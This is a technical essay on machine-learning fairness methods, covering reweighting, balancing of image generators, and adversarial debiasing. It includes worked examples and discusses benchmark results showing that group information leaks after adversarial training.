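Adversarial debiasing and entropy guidance both change records until a classifier has trouble recognising the group. Reweighting leaves every record as it is and changes how much each one counts in training. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe it as a remedy for training data in which past decisions favoured one group. Each record gets the weight

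w = P(group) · P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and outcome if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. Combinations rarer than they would be under independence get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1.

### A worked example with 100 applicants

Suppose a bank approved 36 of the 60 men and 12 of the 40 women in its records. The approval rate is 60% for men, 30% for women and 48% overall. The weight for approved men is 0.6 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.8.

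| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved men | 36 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Refused men | 24 | 1.3 | 31.2 |
| Approved women | 12 | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Refused women | 28 | 0.74 | 20.8 |

The weighted approval rate is 48% for both men (28.8 out of 60) and women (19.2 out of 40). The weighted numbers of men, women and approvals are the same as before.

A training algorithm applies the weights by multiplying each record's loss by its weight. Some algorithms cannot do this, so Kamiran and Calders also suggest resampling, which duplicates some records of approved women and refused men and drops some of approved men and refused women. One version duplicates and drops borderline cases first. In summarising their experiments, they single out this version and a method that changes some of the outcomes, but not reweighting, as reducing discrimination with the least loss of accuracy.

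### Why the group stays visible

A weight depends only on group and outcome, so it does not change which features are typical of approved men or of approved women. In Bayes' rule, reweighting changes only the starting odds, the ratio of men to women among people with the same outcome. These odds fall from 3 to 1.5 for approved people (originally 36 men and 12 women) and rise from 0.86 to 1.5 for those refused. Both odds are now equal, so the outcome alone no longer helps anyone guess the group, which removes 0.06 bits of leakage from the example.

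Reweighting doesn't change the proxies. A record that lists "husband" as the relationship still almost certainly describes a man, whatever its weight. If the features determine the group completely, the leakage is the full entropy of a 60/40 split, 0.97 bits, both before and after reweighting.

In the example, publishing the weights with the records would reveal everyone's sex, even if the bank had deleted the sex column and every proxy. An approved record with a weight of 0.8 must be a man's, and one with a weight of 1.6 must be a woman's.

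### Who bears the cost

Reweighting can equalise the approval rates in the training data without equalising those of the trained model. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, explain what happens in a logistic regression that has the group as an input. With enough data and a correctly specified model, reweighting shifts the log-odds of every prediction for a group by

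log-odds of the overall rate − log-odds of the group's own rate

In the bank example, the shift is −0.49 for men and +0.77 for women. If the lender uses the reweighted model and approves everyone with a predicted probability above 50%, it in effect approves men whose original prediction was above 62% and women whose original prediction was above 32%.

If the model does not receive the group as an input, it can make this adjustment only through proxies, shifting records that look like women's up and records that look like men's down. Reweighting then relies on the same information that the uniform target is meant to remove.

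The shift is larger for women because they are the smaller group. Men make up most of the records, so the overall rate of 48% is closer to the men's 60% than to the women's 30%. Here the smaller group benefits, but when it has the higher rate of positive outcomes, its rate falls by more than the larger group's rises.

Ionescu and colleagues measured this drawback in simulated medical data, where the model predicts who has a condition. They ran each of six scenarios 3,000 times, with 10,000 people each time. In one scenario, the minority made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of them had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighting cut the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points. But the model missed 36.8% of the minority's true cases, up from 30.7%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The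 gap between the groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from the minority's miss rate rising.

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for all six model types tested, so a researcher who checked only accuracy and the fairness gap would not have noticed. For decision trees in this scenario, reweighting created a 4.3-point gap between miss rates that had been almost equal.

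The labels in these simulations were correct, so the result may not carry over to data with biased labels. If a bank wrongly refused women in the past, the approval rate for women in its records is too low, and shifting predictions towards the overall rate may correct it. Ionescu and colleagues make the same point about postpartum depression, which doctors may diagnose less often in groups they screen less.

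### Reweighting without group labels

The formula for the weights requires a group label for every record, which large collections of photos usually lack. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2020) replaces the labels with a smaller reference dataset in which the groups appear in the desired proportions. Neither dataset needs group labels. The goal is to train an image generator on all the photos but have it produce people in the reference dataset's proportions.

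They first train a classifier to tell which of the two datasets a photo came from. If it gives a photo x the probability c(x) of coming from the reference set, the photo's weight is

w(x) = p_ref(x) / p_bias(x) = γ · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

where p_ref and p_bias are the densities of the reference and biased data, and γ is the ratio of biased to reference photos in the classifier's training. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, and it is exact if the classifier outputs the true probabilities.

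Suppose 90% of the photos in the biased set show women, compared with 50% in the reference set, and the classifier sees equal numbers from each set. A photo of a woman is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times as common in the reference set as in the biased set, and a photo of a man is 0.5/0.1 = 5 times as common. The classifier should therefore output 0.36 for women and 0.83 for men. Weighting the women's photos by 0.56 and the men's by 5 makes the biased set count as half women and half men.

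This classifier gets no gender labels, but gender is the only systematic difference between the two sets, so in practice it becomes a group classifier. Its weights can correct the imbalance only if photos reveal the group. A face equally typical of men and women would get a weight of exactly 1, which corrects nothing. Choi and colleagues' theorem about the classifier's best possible loss assumes the extreme case, in which each face could belong to only one group. At a 90/10 split, that best loss is 0.591 nats and their trained classifier reached 0.605, so its weights were probably close to correct.

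Their generator is a BigGAN, a large GAN for images, trained on both datasets. They multiply the loss for each biased photo by its weight and give every reference photo a weight of 1. For the experiments, they split CelebA's celebrity photos into a biased set and a balanced reference set, which ranged from a tenth of the biased set's size to the same size. They used the gender labels only to create these sets and evaluate the results.

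The measure of balance was the *fairness discrepancy*, the distance between the group shares in the generated images and those in the reference set. A separate gender classifier with 98% accuracy counted the groups. The reductions in discrepancy are averaged over all sizes of the reference set.

| Bias in the larger dataset | Compared with equal weights | Compared with a conditional GAN |
|---|---|---|
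| 90% women | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| 80% women | 23.9% | 12.2% |
| Gender and black hair | 32.5% | 4.4% |

The conditional GAN trains on both datasets, with labels marking each photo's source, and then generates images using the reference label. Its results were nearly as good as reweighting's when the researchers tried to balance four combinations of gender and hair colour. A GAN trained on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces, so the biased photos are worth keeping.

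The weights cannot add variety that the photos lack. If a biased set of 10,000 photos includes 1,000 of men, a weight of 5 makes them count as 5,000, but the generator still has only 1,000 examples of men to learn from. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their generated images are more balanced between groups but vary less in other respects.

### Guiding a whole batch

Importance weighting requires training a new generator. *Balancing Act* instead guides an existing diffusion model towards a chosen distribution of groups, such as half men and half women, while the model generates a batch of images. Its main component, the *attribute distribution predictor*, estimates each group's share of the unfinished batch.

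The predictor uses features from the narrowest point of the denoising network, known as the h-space, rather than the images themselves. At each sampling step, a linear classifier turns each image's features into a probability for each group. The predictor adds up these probabilities over the batch to estimate the group shares. A loss measures the distance between this estimate and the chosen distribution, and its gradient is used to shift the features before the network continues. The classifier is trained on features from every noise level, so it avoids the problem ordinary image classifiers have with noisy input. About 2,000 images labelled by an existing classifier are enough to train it.

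A simpler approach would be to assign a gender to each image in advance and guide each one separately. The researchers tested this by sorting generated women into four groups by their distance from a gender classifier's decision boundary and guiding all of them towards "man". The faces near the boundary changed easily, while those far from it came out distorted. This is partly because some facial features have already formed by the time the classifier works well on the noisy images, and forcing a clearly female face to become male then damages the image.

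Batch guidance mostly avoids these cases because of its gradient. Let q be the classifier's probability of "woman" for one image. A small change in that image's score changes the batch average in proportion to q(1 − q), which is greatest at q = 0.5. The next table compares the gradients of batch guidance and of log H in FADE for a batch with too many women. The figures for batch guidance omit a factor that is the same for every image and shrinks to zero as the batch approaches its target.

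| Probability of "woman", q | Push from batch guidance | Push from log H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 towards "man" | 0.81 towards "man" |
| 0.80 | 0.16 towards "man" | 0.44 towards "man" |
| 0.50 | 0.25 towards "man" | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 towards "man" | 0.44 towards "woman" |
| 0.01 | 0.01 towards "man" | 0.81 towards "woman" |

Unlike entropy guidance, batch guidance barely changes images that the classifier clearly assigns to one group, and it pushes borderline images across the decision boundary into the group that has too few people in the batch.

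The main experiment used a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, and generated 10,000 images for each method and attribute. The researchers report the fairness discrepancy and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Gender: discrepancy | Gender: FID | Race: discrepancy | Eyeglasses: discrepancy |
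|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.178 | 54.6 | 0.334 | 0.251 |
| Guiding each image | 0.113 | 51.5 | 0.184 | 0.118 |
| Guiding the batch | 0.049 | 50.3 | 0.113 | 0.014 |
| Editing features directly | 0.001 | 37.4 | 0.214 | 0.330 |

For gender, a discrepancy of 0.178 corresponds to a split of about 63% to 37%, and 0.049 to about 53% to 47%. Batch guidance beats guiding each image separately on every measure in the table. Editing the features directly has the best figures for gender, but the researchers found visible artefacts and collapsed faces in its output. The discrepancy uses only the classifier's average prediction, so it does not reflect these failures, and a batch of ambiguous faces would also get a perfect score.

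Batch size matters because the predictor estimates a distribution from the batch. The discrepancy for gender fell from 0.108 with batches of two images to 0.049 with batches of 50, and batches larger than 50 helped little more.

The case against guiding each image is weaker on Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. For images of doctors, guiding each image reduced the discrepancy from 0.355 to 0.021, and guiding the batch reduced it to 0.015. The FID values were also close, at 68.4 and 67.4. For firefighters, the discrepancy stayed above 0.09 with both methods, while an earlier method that edits the prompt reached 0.036.

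### Newer methods for image generators

A service that produces one image per request has no batch to balance. It could choose a gender at random each time, but a small set of images would often be unbalanced. Among ten images with a 50% chance of a woman, the number of women has a standard deviation of 1.6. *FairGen* (Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a memory of past outputs, which groups similar prompts and records how often each gender has appeared for them. If most of the programmers so far were men, the system steers the next one towards "woman". It computes the denoising network's predictions for two versions of the prompt, one with a female programmer and one with a male, and adds the difference between them to the normal prediction.

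Keeping separate records for different prompts matters because a model can draw equal numbers of men and women overall while drawing every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman. *FairGen* aims to balance gender within each kind of prompt, much as reweighting makes approval rates equal for men and women.

On Stable Diffusion 2, it reduced the gender bias score from 0.734 to 0.231. The next best method, which retrains the model, reached 0.339. Kang and colleagues define the score as the absolute difference between a group's actual and target shares. With a target of one half, that difference cannot exceed 0.5, so the published scores must be on some other scale. They are useful for ranking the methods, but they do not give the actual shares of men and women.

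Changing a person's group can also change the rest of the picture. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, asked for images of a successful man with his house. Earlier debiasing methods produced more Black and Indian men but also changed the houses, associating some racial groups with run-down homes. The debiasing thus made the background a new proxy for race.

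For each image, Entanglement-Free Attention picks a group, with every group equally likely, and strengthens that group's features only where the person appears. It does this in the network's cross-attention layers, which determine how strongly each part of the image responds to each word of the prompt. During training, the added component learns from masks that outline the person to leave the background unchanged, and it doesn't need masks afterwards.

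Park and colleagues measured imbalance for 36 occupations on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (only one group). The average fell from 0.71 to 0.06 for gender and from 0.60 to 0.04 for race. They generated 160 images per occupation, and choosing the gender of each image by a fair coin flip would give an average of about 0.06, so the remaining gender imbalance is no larger than expected by chance. The result shows that assigning a group to each image in advance can work well when the method does not depend on a classifier's gradient.

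All these methods need someone to name the groups. Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas try to avoid this requirement in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their method, SelfDebias, generates 2,000 images for a prompt and clusters them by similarity, using the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It then guides new batches towards an even spread over the clusters.

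SelfDebias does use an entropy objective, though a different one from FADE's. Let P be the average, over a batch, of each image's degrees of membership in the K clusters. The method minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and a target distribution. If the target is uniform, this divergence is

log K − H(P)

so minimising it is the same as maximising the entropy of P. The entropy is that of the batch average, not of each image's prediction, and the categories are clusters that the method finds, not protected groups. When SelfDebias splits clusters into smaller ones, it also gives the smaller ones less weight, so the target is no longer exactly uniform.

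With two clusters, which happened to match gender, SelfDebias reduced the gender discrepancy on Stable Diffusion from 0.317 to 0.009. The published figure for *Balancing Act*, which needs gender labels, is 0.024. But in the sample images that Vardhana and colleagues print, the share of men rose only from 22% to 44%, which is less balanced than 0.009 implies. The clusters match race less well than gender. With finer clusters, the discrepancy for race fell from 0.387 to 0.237, compared with 0.188 for *Balancing Act*. The images also became less realistic, with FID rising from 72 to 87.

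### Which aim suits which use

If the purpose is to show people fairly, as in illustrations or a test set for face recognition, the right aim is a balanced set of recognisable people. Unequal shares can also be reasonable. Kang and colleagues note that some users will want the proportions found in society, and both their method and *Balancing Act* accept unequal targets.

Images balanced across groups can still show which group each person belongs to. *Balancing Act* describes an experiment with a classifier that predicts race. Trained on 10,000 photos of White people and 1,000 of Black people, the classifier recognised 76% of Black women and 70% of Black men correctly. After the researchers added 9,000 generated images of Black people, both figures rose to about 91%. The generated faces must have carried clear signs of race. That is useful for training a race classifier, but it would be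 a failure if the goal were to conceal race.

For training data, the choice depends on what the user wants to prevent. If a lender wants to stop its model from repeating an association between sex and approval, reweighting may be enough, and the model still learns from real records. Balanced synthetic data can also help. Choi and colleagues trained a classifier on biased real photos to predict which faces CelebA labels as attractive. Adding images from their reweighted generator reduced the difference in demographic parity from 0.038 to 0.002, although accuracy fell from 79% to 75%. They define this measure as a difference between two classifiers but don't say what the second one is, so the figures can't be compared with demographic parity gaps in other papers.

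Neither reweighting nor balancing the groups helps prevent recipients of the data from inferring someone's group, because both leave the proxies in place. Preventing this requires changing the records or representations themselves, as the uniform target and adversarial debiasing do.

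## Confusion, gradient reversal and oversampling compared on one image benchmark

Few experiments test reweighting, adversarial debiasing and the uniform target under the same conditions. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) compared versions of all three in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, using image classifiers rather than generators. They replaced reweighting with oversampling, which shows rare images more often during training. For the uniform target, they used the confusion loss from Tzeng and colleagues' work on camera types.

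### The CIFAR-10S benchmark

CIFAR-10S is a skewed version of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photos in each of ten classes. Wang and colleagues converted 5% of these photos to greyscale in five of the classes and 95% in the other five. Half the training images are therefore in colour, but class and colour are strongly associated. The task is to predict the class, and colour stands in for the sensitive attribute. The test set contains every test photo twice, once in colour and once in greyscale. A classifier that uses colour to predict the class does badly on this test, so accuracy also measures bias.

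An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10S classified 89.0% of the colour test images correctly. The same network reached 93.0% after training on greyscale images alone and 95.1% after training on colour images alone. The skew therefore lowered accuracy more than removing colour from the training images did. The network trained on CIFAR-10S tended to classify colour photos as one of the five classes that had mostly been in colour during training.

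| Method | Mean accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 88.5% | 0.074 |
| Oversampling | 89.1% | 0.066 |
| Uniform confusion | 83.8% | 0.101 |
| Gradient reversal with projection | 84.1% | 0.094 |
| One classifier for all 20 class–colour pairs | 90.3% | 0.040 |
| One classifier per domain, scores summed | 92.0% | 0.004 |

To compute the bias score, Wang and colleagues take the test images that the classifier assigns to each class and find the share from whichever domain, colour or greyscale, is more common among them. They subtract one half and average over the classes, so an unbiased classifier scores zero.

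The paper's text gives 83.4% for uniform confusion, not 83.8%, but this doesn't change the ranking. The difference between the two adversarial methods is well within their margins of error, which are about one point each. Both lost more than four points of accuracy and had a higher bias score than the network without debiasing, which means that training meant to hide colour made their predictions depend on it more.

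Oversampling helped only a little. Balancing a class requires showing the network each of the 250 rare images 19 times as often as each of the 4,750 common ones, and the network can memorise the rare images. Random cropping and flipping limited this memorisation. Without them, accuracy with oversampling fell to 79.2%.

### Gradient projection

Brian Hu Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell introduced gradient projection in 2018 to fix a weakness of gradient reversal. Improving the main task can make the group easier to detect, and this effect may outweigh the reversed gradient. Let g be the gradient of the task loss with respect to the network's weights, and h the gradient of the group classifier's loss. The two methods change the weights in these directions:

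reversal alone: −g + α · h

with projection: −(g − (g·h / |h|²) · h) + α · h

The expression in brackets is g without its component along h, so for a small step the task can no longer affect the group classifier's loss.

Suppose the network has two weights, with g = (3, 1), h = (2, 0) and α = 1. Reversal alone gives the direction (−1, −1). Its dot product with h is −2, so the group classifier's loss falls and the group becomes easier to detect. Projection gives the direction (2, −1), whose dot product with h is +4, so that loss rises. But its dot product with g is +5, so the task loss rises too, because projection prioritises hiding the group over the task.

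Wang and colleagues applied this method to the network's class scores and applied the confusion loss to its last layer of features. They also tried other combinations, including the confusion loss with projection, and got similar results.

### Why hiding colour cost accuracy

A representation that identifies the class perfectly and contains no other trace of colour would still allow colour to be guessed with 95% accuracy on the training images, because class and colour are correlated. Their mutual information is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. An encoder can reduce the colour information in its representation below this level only by making the mostly-colour classes harder to tell from the mostly-greyscale ones.

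Wang and colleagues' two-dimensional plots of the features after gradient reversal with projection fit this explanation. Colour and greyscale images are mixed together, as intended, but the classes also overlap. Weighting the group classifier's training images so that class no longer predicts colour should reduce the conflict. The adversarial methods in the table do not use such weighting.

Despite the loss of accuracy, adversarial training also failed to remove all the colour information from the learned features. Wang and colleagues trained support vector machines to recognise colour from these features. Colour-recognition accuracy was 99.0% before adversarial training and 78.2% after it, compared with 50% for guessing.

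Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the features of a network that had been trained only on colour images and so had no skew to learn from. This classifier told colour from greyscale 82% of the time. Adversarial training had therefore left only slightly less leakage than ordinary object recognition produces. They infer that features useful for recognising objects also reveal whether an image is in colour, so removing the colour information damages recognition. That is plausible, but finding this information in the features doesn't show that the network needs it.

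### Domain-independent training

The most accurate method is *domain-independent training*, which is not designed to hide colour. It uses two ten-class classifiers that share one network. Colour images train one classifier and greyscale images train the other, while both kinds train the shared network. At test time, the method adds the two classifiers' scores for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. It requires images to be labelled as colour or greyscale during training but not afterwards.

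Adding the two classifiers' scores works because their biases cancel. The colour classifier is trained on 19 times as many images of a mostly-colour class as of a mostly-greyscale one, which raises the mostly-colour class's score by about log 19 relative to the other's. The greyscale classifier has the same bias in reverse.

Correcting for the class frequencies is not enough by itself. Wang and colleagues also tried this correction with only the classifier that matched each test image, and accuracy was just 88.9%. That classifier had learned half of the classes from 250 images each. Adding the scores makes use of the other classifier, which had learned those classes from 4,750 images each.

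The single classifier for all 20 class–colour pairs also uses the colour labels. It reached 87.3%, or 90.3% after a correction for how common each pair was in training. One drawback is that it has to learn to separate colour cats from greyscale cats, which the task does not require.

### Other images, and less data

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other pairs of domains. In the most realistic version, the second domain was photos of similar objects from ImageNet, another image collection. Domain-independent training again did best, at 83.5%, compared with 79.4% without debiasing. The confusion loss reached 74.1% and gradient reversal 73.1%. Oversampling, at 78.6%, now did slightly worse than no debiasing, because the network overfitted to the repeated rare images.

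Another test of the methods used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos. The task was to recognise attributes such as smiling, and the sensitive attribute was gender. The measure was mean average precision, which is high when the model ranks photos with an attribute above those without it. For each attribute, the photos of men with it had the same total weight as the photos of women with it.

Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri (2021), in *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation*, later reran the comparison with 5% of the training images. On CIFAR-10S, that leaves 250 images per class, of which only 12 or 13 are of the rarer kind. The table combines their results with Wang and colleagues' figures for the full CelebA dataset.

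| Method | CIFAR-10S, 5% of images (accuracy) | CelebA, all images (precision) | CelebA, 5% of images (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 41.6% | 74.7% | 65.3% |
| Oversampling | 51.7% | 77.6% | – |
| Uniform confusion | 42.6% | 71.9% | 56.8% |
| Gradient reversal with projection | 42.6% | – | – |
| One classifier per domain, scores summed | 58.8% | 76.3% | 65.7% |

Oversampling performed best on the full CelebA dataset. Wang and colleagues had expected this, since the photos of men and women are fairly similar, the dataset is large and the imbalance is milder. On average, 80% of the photos with a given attribute show the same gender. Domain-independent training helped most with the most unbalanced attributes, such as baldness. The confusion loss again reduced precision, and the model trained with it linked attributes to gender more strongly than the ordinary model did. Each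 result comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

With little data, the confusion loss no longer hurt accuracy on CIFAR-10S, but its one-point gain is within the margin of error. On CelebA, it lost 8.5 points. Mazumder and colleagues also improved the ordinary model without colour labels, by training it to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and to imitate an earlier version of itself. Accuracy on the small CIFAR-10S rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the bias score fell from 0.349 to 0.076. Much of the model's bias on the small dataset may therefore have come from poor features.

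### Whether the ranking held in 2025 and 2026

No comparison from these two years seems to test a confusion or entropy loss against both oversampling and domain-independent training. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating debiasing methods on images, includes domain-independent training but not the confusion loss.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) is the closest match in breadth. Its adversarial method comes from Madras and colleagues and raises the group classifier's error rather than its entropy. Tan, Hu and Zhang tuned every method separately on seven datasets. Three of the datasets show how much the ranking of methods changed.

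| Method | CelebA, wavy hair | Facet, visible face | Waterbirds, bird type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 86.6% | 67.6% | 85.6% |
| Resampling | 86.4% | 67.6% | 87.4% |
| One classifier per group | 86.4% | 67.3% | 74.6% |
| Adversarial | 86.6% | 70.7% | 85.7% |

Here adversarial training did not hurt performance, and separate classifiers did badly on Waterbirds, where the birds' backgrounds define the groups. Differences in design may explain this. One is that the separate classifiers need to know the group at test time, which makes them more like the version that reached 88.9% on CIFAR-10S than the one that reached 92.0%.

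The rules for choosing a model also differed. Tan and colleagues preferred models that did not reduce accuracy for any group, which can favour a weak adversary. They did not report leakage, so their adversarial models may have hidden very little group information. For CelebA, Wang and colleagues accepted only adversarial models that had lowered the gender classifier's accuracy by at least one point.

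Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu (2026) include a confusion loss in *LesionTABE*. They trained models to recognise malignant skin lesions while hiding skin tone, and measured fairness by dividing the lowest detection rate among skin-tone groups by the highest. On photos from a new source, the method with the confusion loss scored 0.56, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary model, and its balanced accuracy was 5% higher in relative terms.

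That comparison changes two things, because the debiased model also used features from a network trained on skin images. An ordinary model with the same features scored 0.47. The margin of error on the 0.56 is 0.11, and only 6 of the 1,090 malignant test images show the two darkest skin types. The study suggests that a confusion loss does not have to reduce accuracy, but it does not compare the loss with oversampling by skin tone or with domain-independent training.

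Klein and Nabi compare entropy with the zero-sum game, but not with the other two approaches. Their CIFAR-100 figures for the zero-sum game are doubtful. They list 74% accuracy for the broad category and 80% for the exact class, although the exact class determines the category. The same two numbers appear in their German credit results, so this is probably a copying error.

### From classifiers to generators

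Hiding a group also conflicts with preserving a label in synthetic data, and the conflict is greater when the two are more closely associated. In CIFAR-10S, the class gives 0.71 bits of information about colour, whereas in Adult, income gives only about 0.04 bits about sex. A generator can therefore hide sex on Adult with much less damage to the income label, which may partly explain why entropy guidance in FADE lowered accuracy there by only 0.6 points. The drop of nearly five points on CIFAR-10S is a poor guide to the loss on tables like Adult, but a better one for data in which group and outcome almost coincide.

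Colour is also an artificial attribute, since a simple formula converts any colour photo to greyscale. No formula can turn a man's record into that of an otherwise identical woman. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that gender is more fluid and harder to detect than their two domains, colour and greyscale. Tan and colleagues advise caution with datasets built on artificial associations. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, which was harder to achieve with social groups.

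The benchmark measures accuracy on balanced images, not how well a method hides colour. Domain-independent training could score highest even if its features revealed the colour of every image. Its 92.0% accuracy is therefore irrelevant to a bank that wants to publish records without revealing anyone's sex.

The method also does not produce any records. A lender could use it to train a model on synthetic applicants only if each record came with a group label, which FairGAN's records have and FADE's do not. An encoder can discard colour from a hidden layer, but an image generator has to give every pixel some colour or shade of grey.

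The balanced test transfers more easily, because it can evaluate a classifier trained on any images. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) uses a version of CIFAR-10S with a 90% skew to study distillation, which compresses a training set into a much smaller synthetic one.

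## Race, gender and age in tweets: what a second classifier recovered

On CIFAR-10S, a support vector machine could still recognise colour from features after adversarial training meant to remove it. A year earlier, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) had reported the same problem with the race, gender and age of people who write tweets. This test is especially informative because the new classifier that recovered these attributes had the same architecture as the one used in adversarial training and learned from the same tweets.

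### The tweets and the encoder

The race experiments use DIAL, a collection of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. An earlier model had estimated each user's race from their location and words. Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets that the model assigned to African-American or Standard American English with more than 80% confidence, and they treat the two dialects as proxies for Black and White authors. Because the label depends partly on the wording, race is unusually easy to detect in this dataset.

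The gender and age experiments used PAN16, which has up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 users. Annotators consulted LinkedIn profiles to record each user's gender and whether they were over or under 35.

The encoder had to support one of two harmless tasks. The sentiment task was to predict whether a tweet had contained happy or sad emojis, and the mention task was to predict whether it had named another user. Elazar and Goldberg deleted the emojis and user names beforehand. Each experiment used at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing, with the groups equally common within each task label. The base rate is therefore 50% and, unlike on CIFAR-10S, the task label doesn't help predict the group.

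The encoder is an LSTM, a network that reads a tweet word by word and outputs 300 numbers. Elazar and Goldberg trained it by gradient reversal against a group classifier with one hidden layer. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output.

| Task | Sensitive attribute | Fresh classifier, ordinary encoder | Training classifier's distance from 50% | Fresh classifier, adversarial encoder |
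|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 1.0 points | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 3.9 points | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 0.5 points | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 0.4 points | 57.3% |

With 10,000 test tweets, chance alone would rarely move a result by more than one percentage point, so all four attributes clearly leaked. The training classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to how much they leaked. It was closest to 50% on gender and age, where adversarial training had reduced leakage least. The fresh classifier's margin over guessing shrank by 16% for gender (from 10.1 to 8.5 points) and 22% for age, compared with 59% for race on the sentiment task.

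The gender and age figures come from 170,000 tweets by 436 people, so the same authors probably appear in both the training and test sets. A classifier could then get some answers right by recognising an author's style rather than general signs of gender or age.

### Why the fresh classifier succeeds

During training, the encoder responds only to what the classifier currently uses. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, both higher on average for women. If the classifier relies on the first number, its reversed gradient makes the encoder change that number and leave the second alone. The classifier then learns to use the second number, the encoder changes that one, and the first can become informative again. Because the classifier's weights are always slightly out of date, its accuracy stays near 50% even though the representation reveals gender throughout. A new classifier trains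 on a representation that no longer changes, so it has time to learn how the representation reveals gender.

This lag may not be the whole explanation. Elazar and Goldberg also tried resetting the classifier's weights every few epochs and letting it train alone for a while before its gradient reached the encoder. Neither change helped more than the stronger adversaries described below.

They ruled out the possibility that the encoder had removed information about race only from the tweets it was trained on. They trained new classifiers on the encodings of 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. On the sentiment task, the classifiers recovered race with 62.2% accuracy, so the encodings of the training tweets also contained information about race.

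Race was also easier to recover from tweets not used in adversarial training. On a further 166,000 such tweets, the fresh classifier's accuracy at predicting race from the sentiment task's representations rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. The new set is as large as the original training set, which suggests that the classifier was also trained on it. If so, the original accuracy was low partly because the classifier had learned from the encoder's own training tweets, whose representations differ from those of new tweets.

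Some authors were much easier to identify than the average implies. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten random seeds. At least nine of the ten fresh classifiers gave the same label to 946 test tweets, and that label was correct for 776 (82%). Words in the consistently recognised tweets were rarer in the training data than words in tweets that split the classifiers evenly. The encoder probably had too few examples of the rare words to learn to hide what they reveal.

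### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried three ways of strengthening the adversary: a larger hidden layer, a heavier weight on the reversed gradient, and several classifiers at once. The table gives the fresh classifier's accuracy for the best setting of the first two and for an ensemble of five.

| Adversary | Race (sentiment task) | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
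| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger hidden layer | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Heavier weight | 57.3% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five classifiers | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No method was best for all three attributes, and none lowered the second classifier's accuracy to 50%. The scores for the best settings understate leakage because they are the lowest of several on the same test tweets. Strengthening the adversary did not reliably reduce leakage. With 5,000 hidden units, age leaked slightly more than with no adversary (60.2% compared with 59.4%). The encoder also could no longer predict sentiment when the adversary had five times the standard weight or used ten classifiers.

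Elazar and Goldberg then correlated race with sentiment, so that 80% of the happy tweets came from one group and 80% of the sad ones from the other. They still trained and tested the fresh classifier on balanced tweets, so it could not use sentiment to guess race. Its accuracy was 73.5% with no adversary, 60.6% with the standard one and 58.6% with five adversaries. Every adversary with a larger hidden layer left more leakage than the standard one.

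### What carries over to entropy

Elazar and Goldberg used gradient reversal rather than entropy maximisation, so their percentages do not show how much group information a uniform target would have left. The reason for the failure also applies to methods such as MaxEnt-ARL. Their encoder learns about the group only through one classifier at its current weights, and a uniform output may mean that those weights are out of date.

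Maximising entropy should make the encoder and classifier react less to each other's changes, because the objective stops changing the encoder once the classifier's output is uniform. But the encoder then gets no signal about any remaining group information until the classifier finds it. A uniform output is still somewhat stronger evidence that group information has been removed than 50% accuracy, which a classifier can also reach by being confidently wrong half the time.

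The problem should be worse with a frozen classifier, as in FADE. In the example with two numbers, guidance would neutralise the first and never receive a signal about the second. The diffusion model's pull towards realistic records could limit the damage, because changing one proxy may also change others that go with it. A smaller table could also help, since Adult's dozen or so columns leave fewer places for group information to remain than a list of 300 numbers. Tests would be needed to show whether either effect is strong enough to rely on.

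### The same pattern in mice and X-rays

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found the same pattern in biology. They trained a network to predict a mouse's age from its gene activity while hiding its sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the source study. To keep the opposing classifier strong, they updated it five times for every two encoder updates. Its predictions became less and less correlated with the true attributes, so the encoder appeared to be hiding them.

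A logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about race, gender and age. Paul and colleagues compared it with the same regression trained on shuffled labels, to measure what chance alone would give. Increasing the adversarial weight usually reduced the leakage, but not always. A nonlinear classifier might have recovered more.

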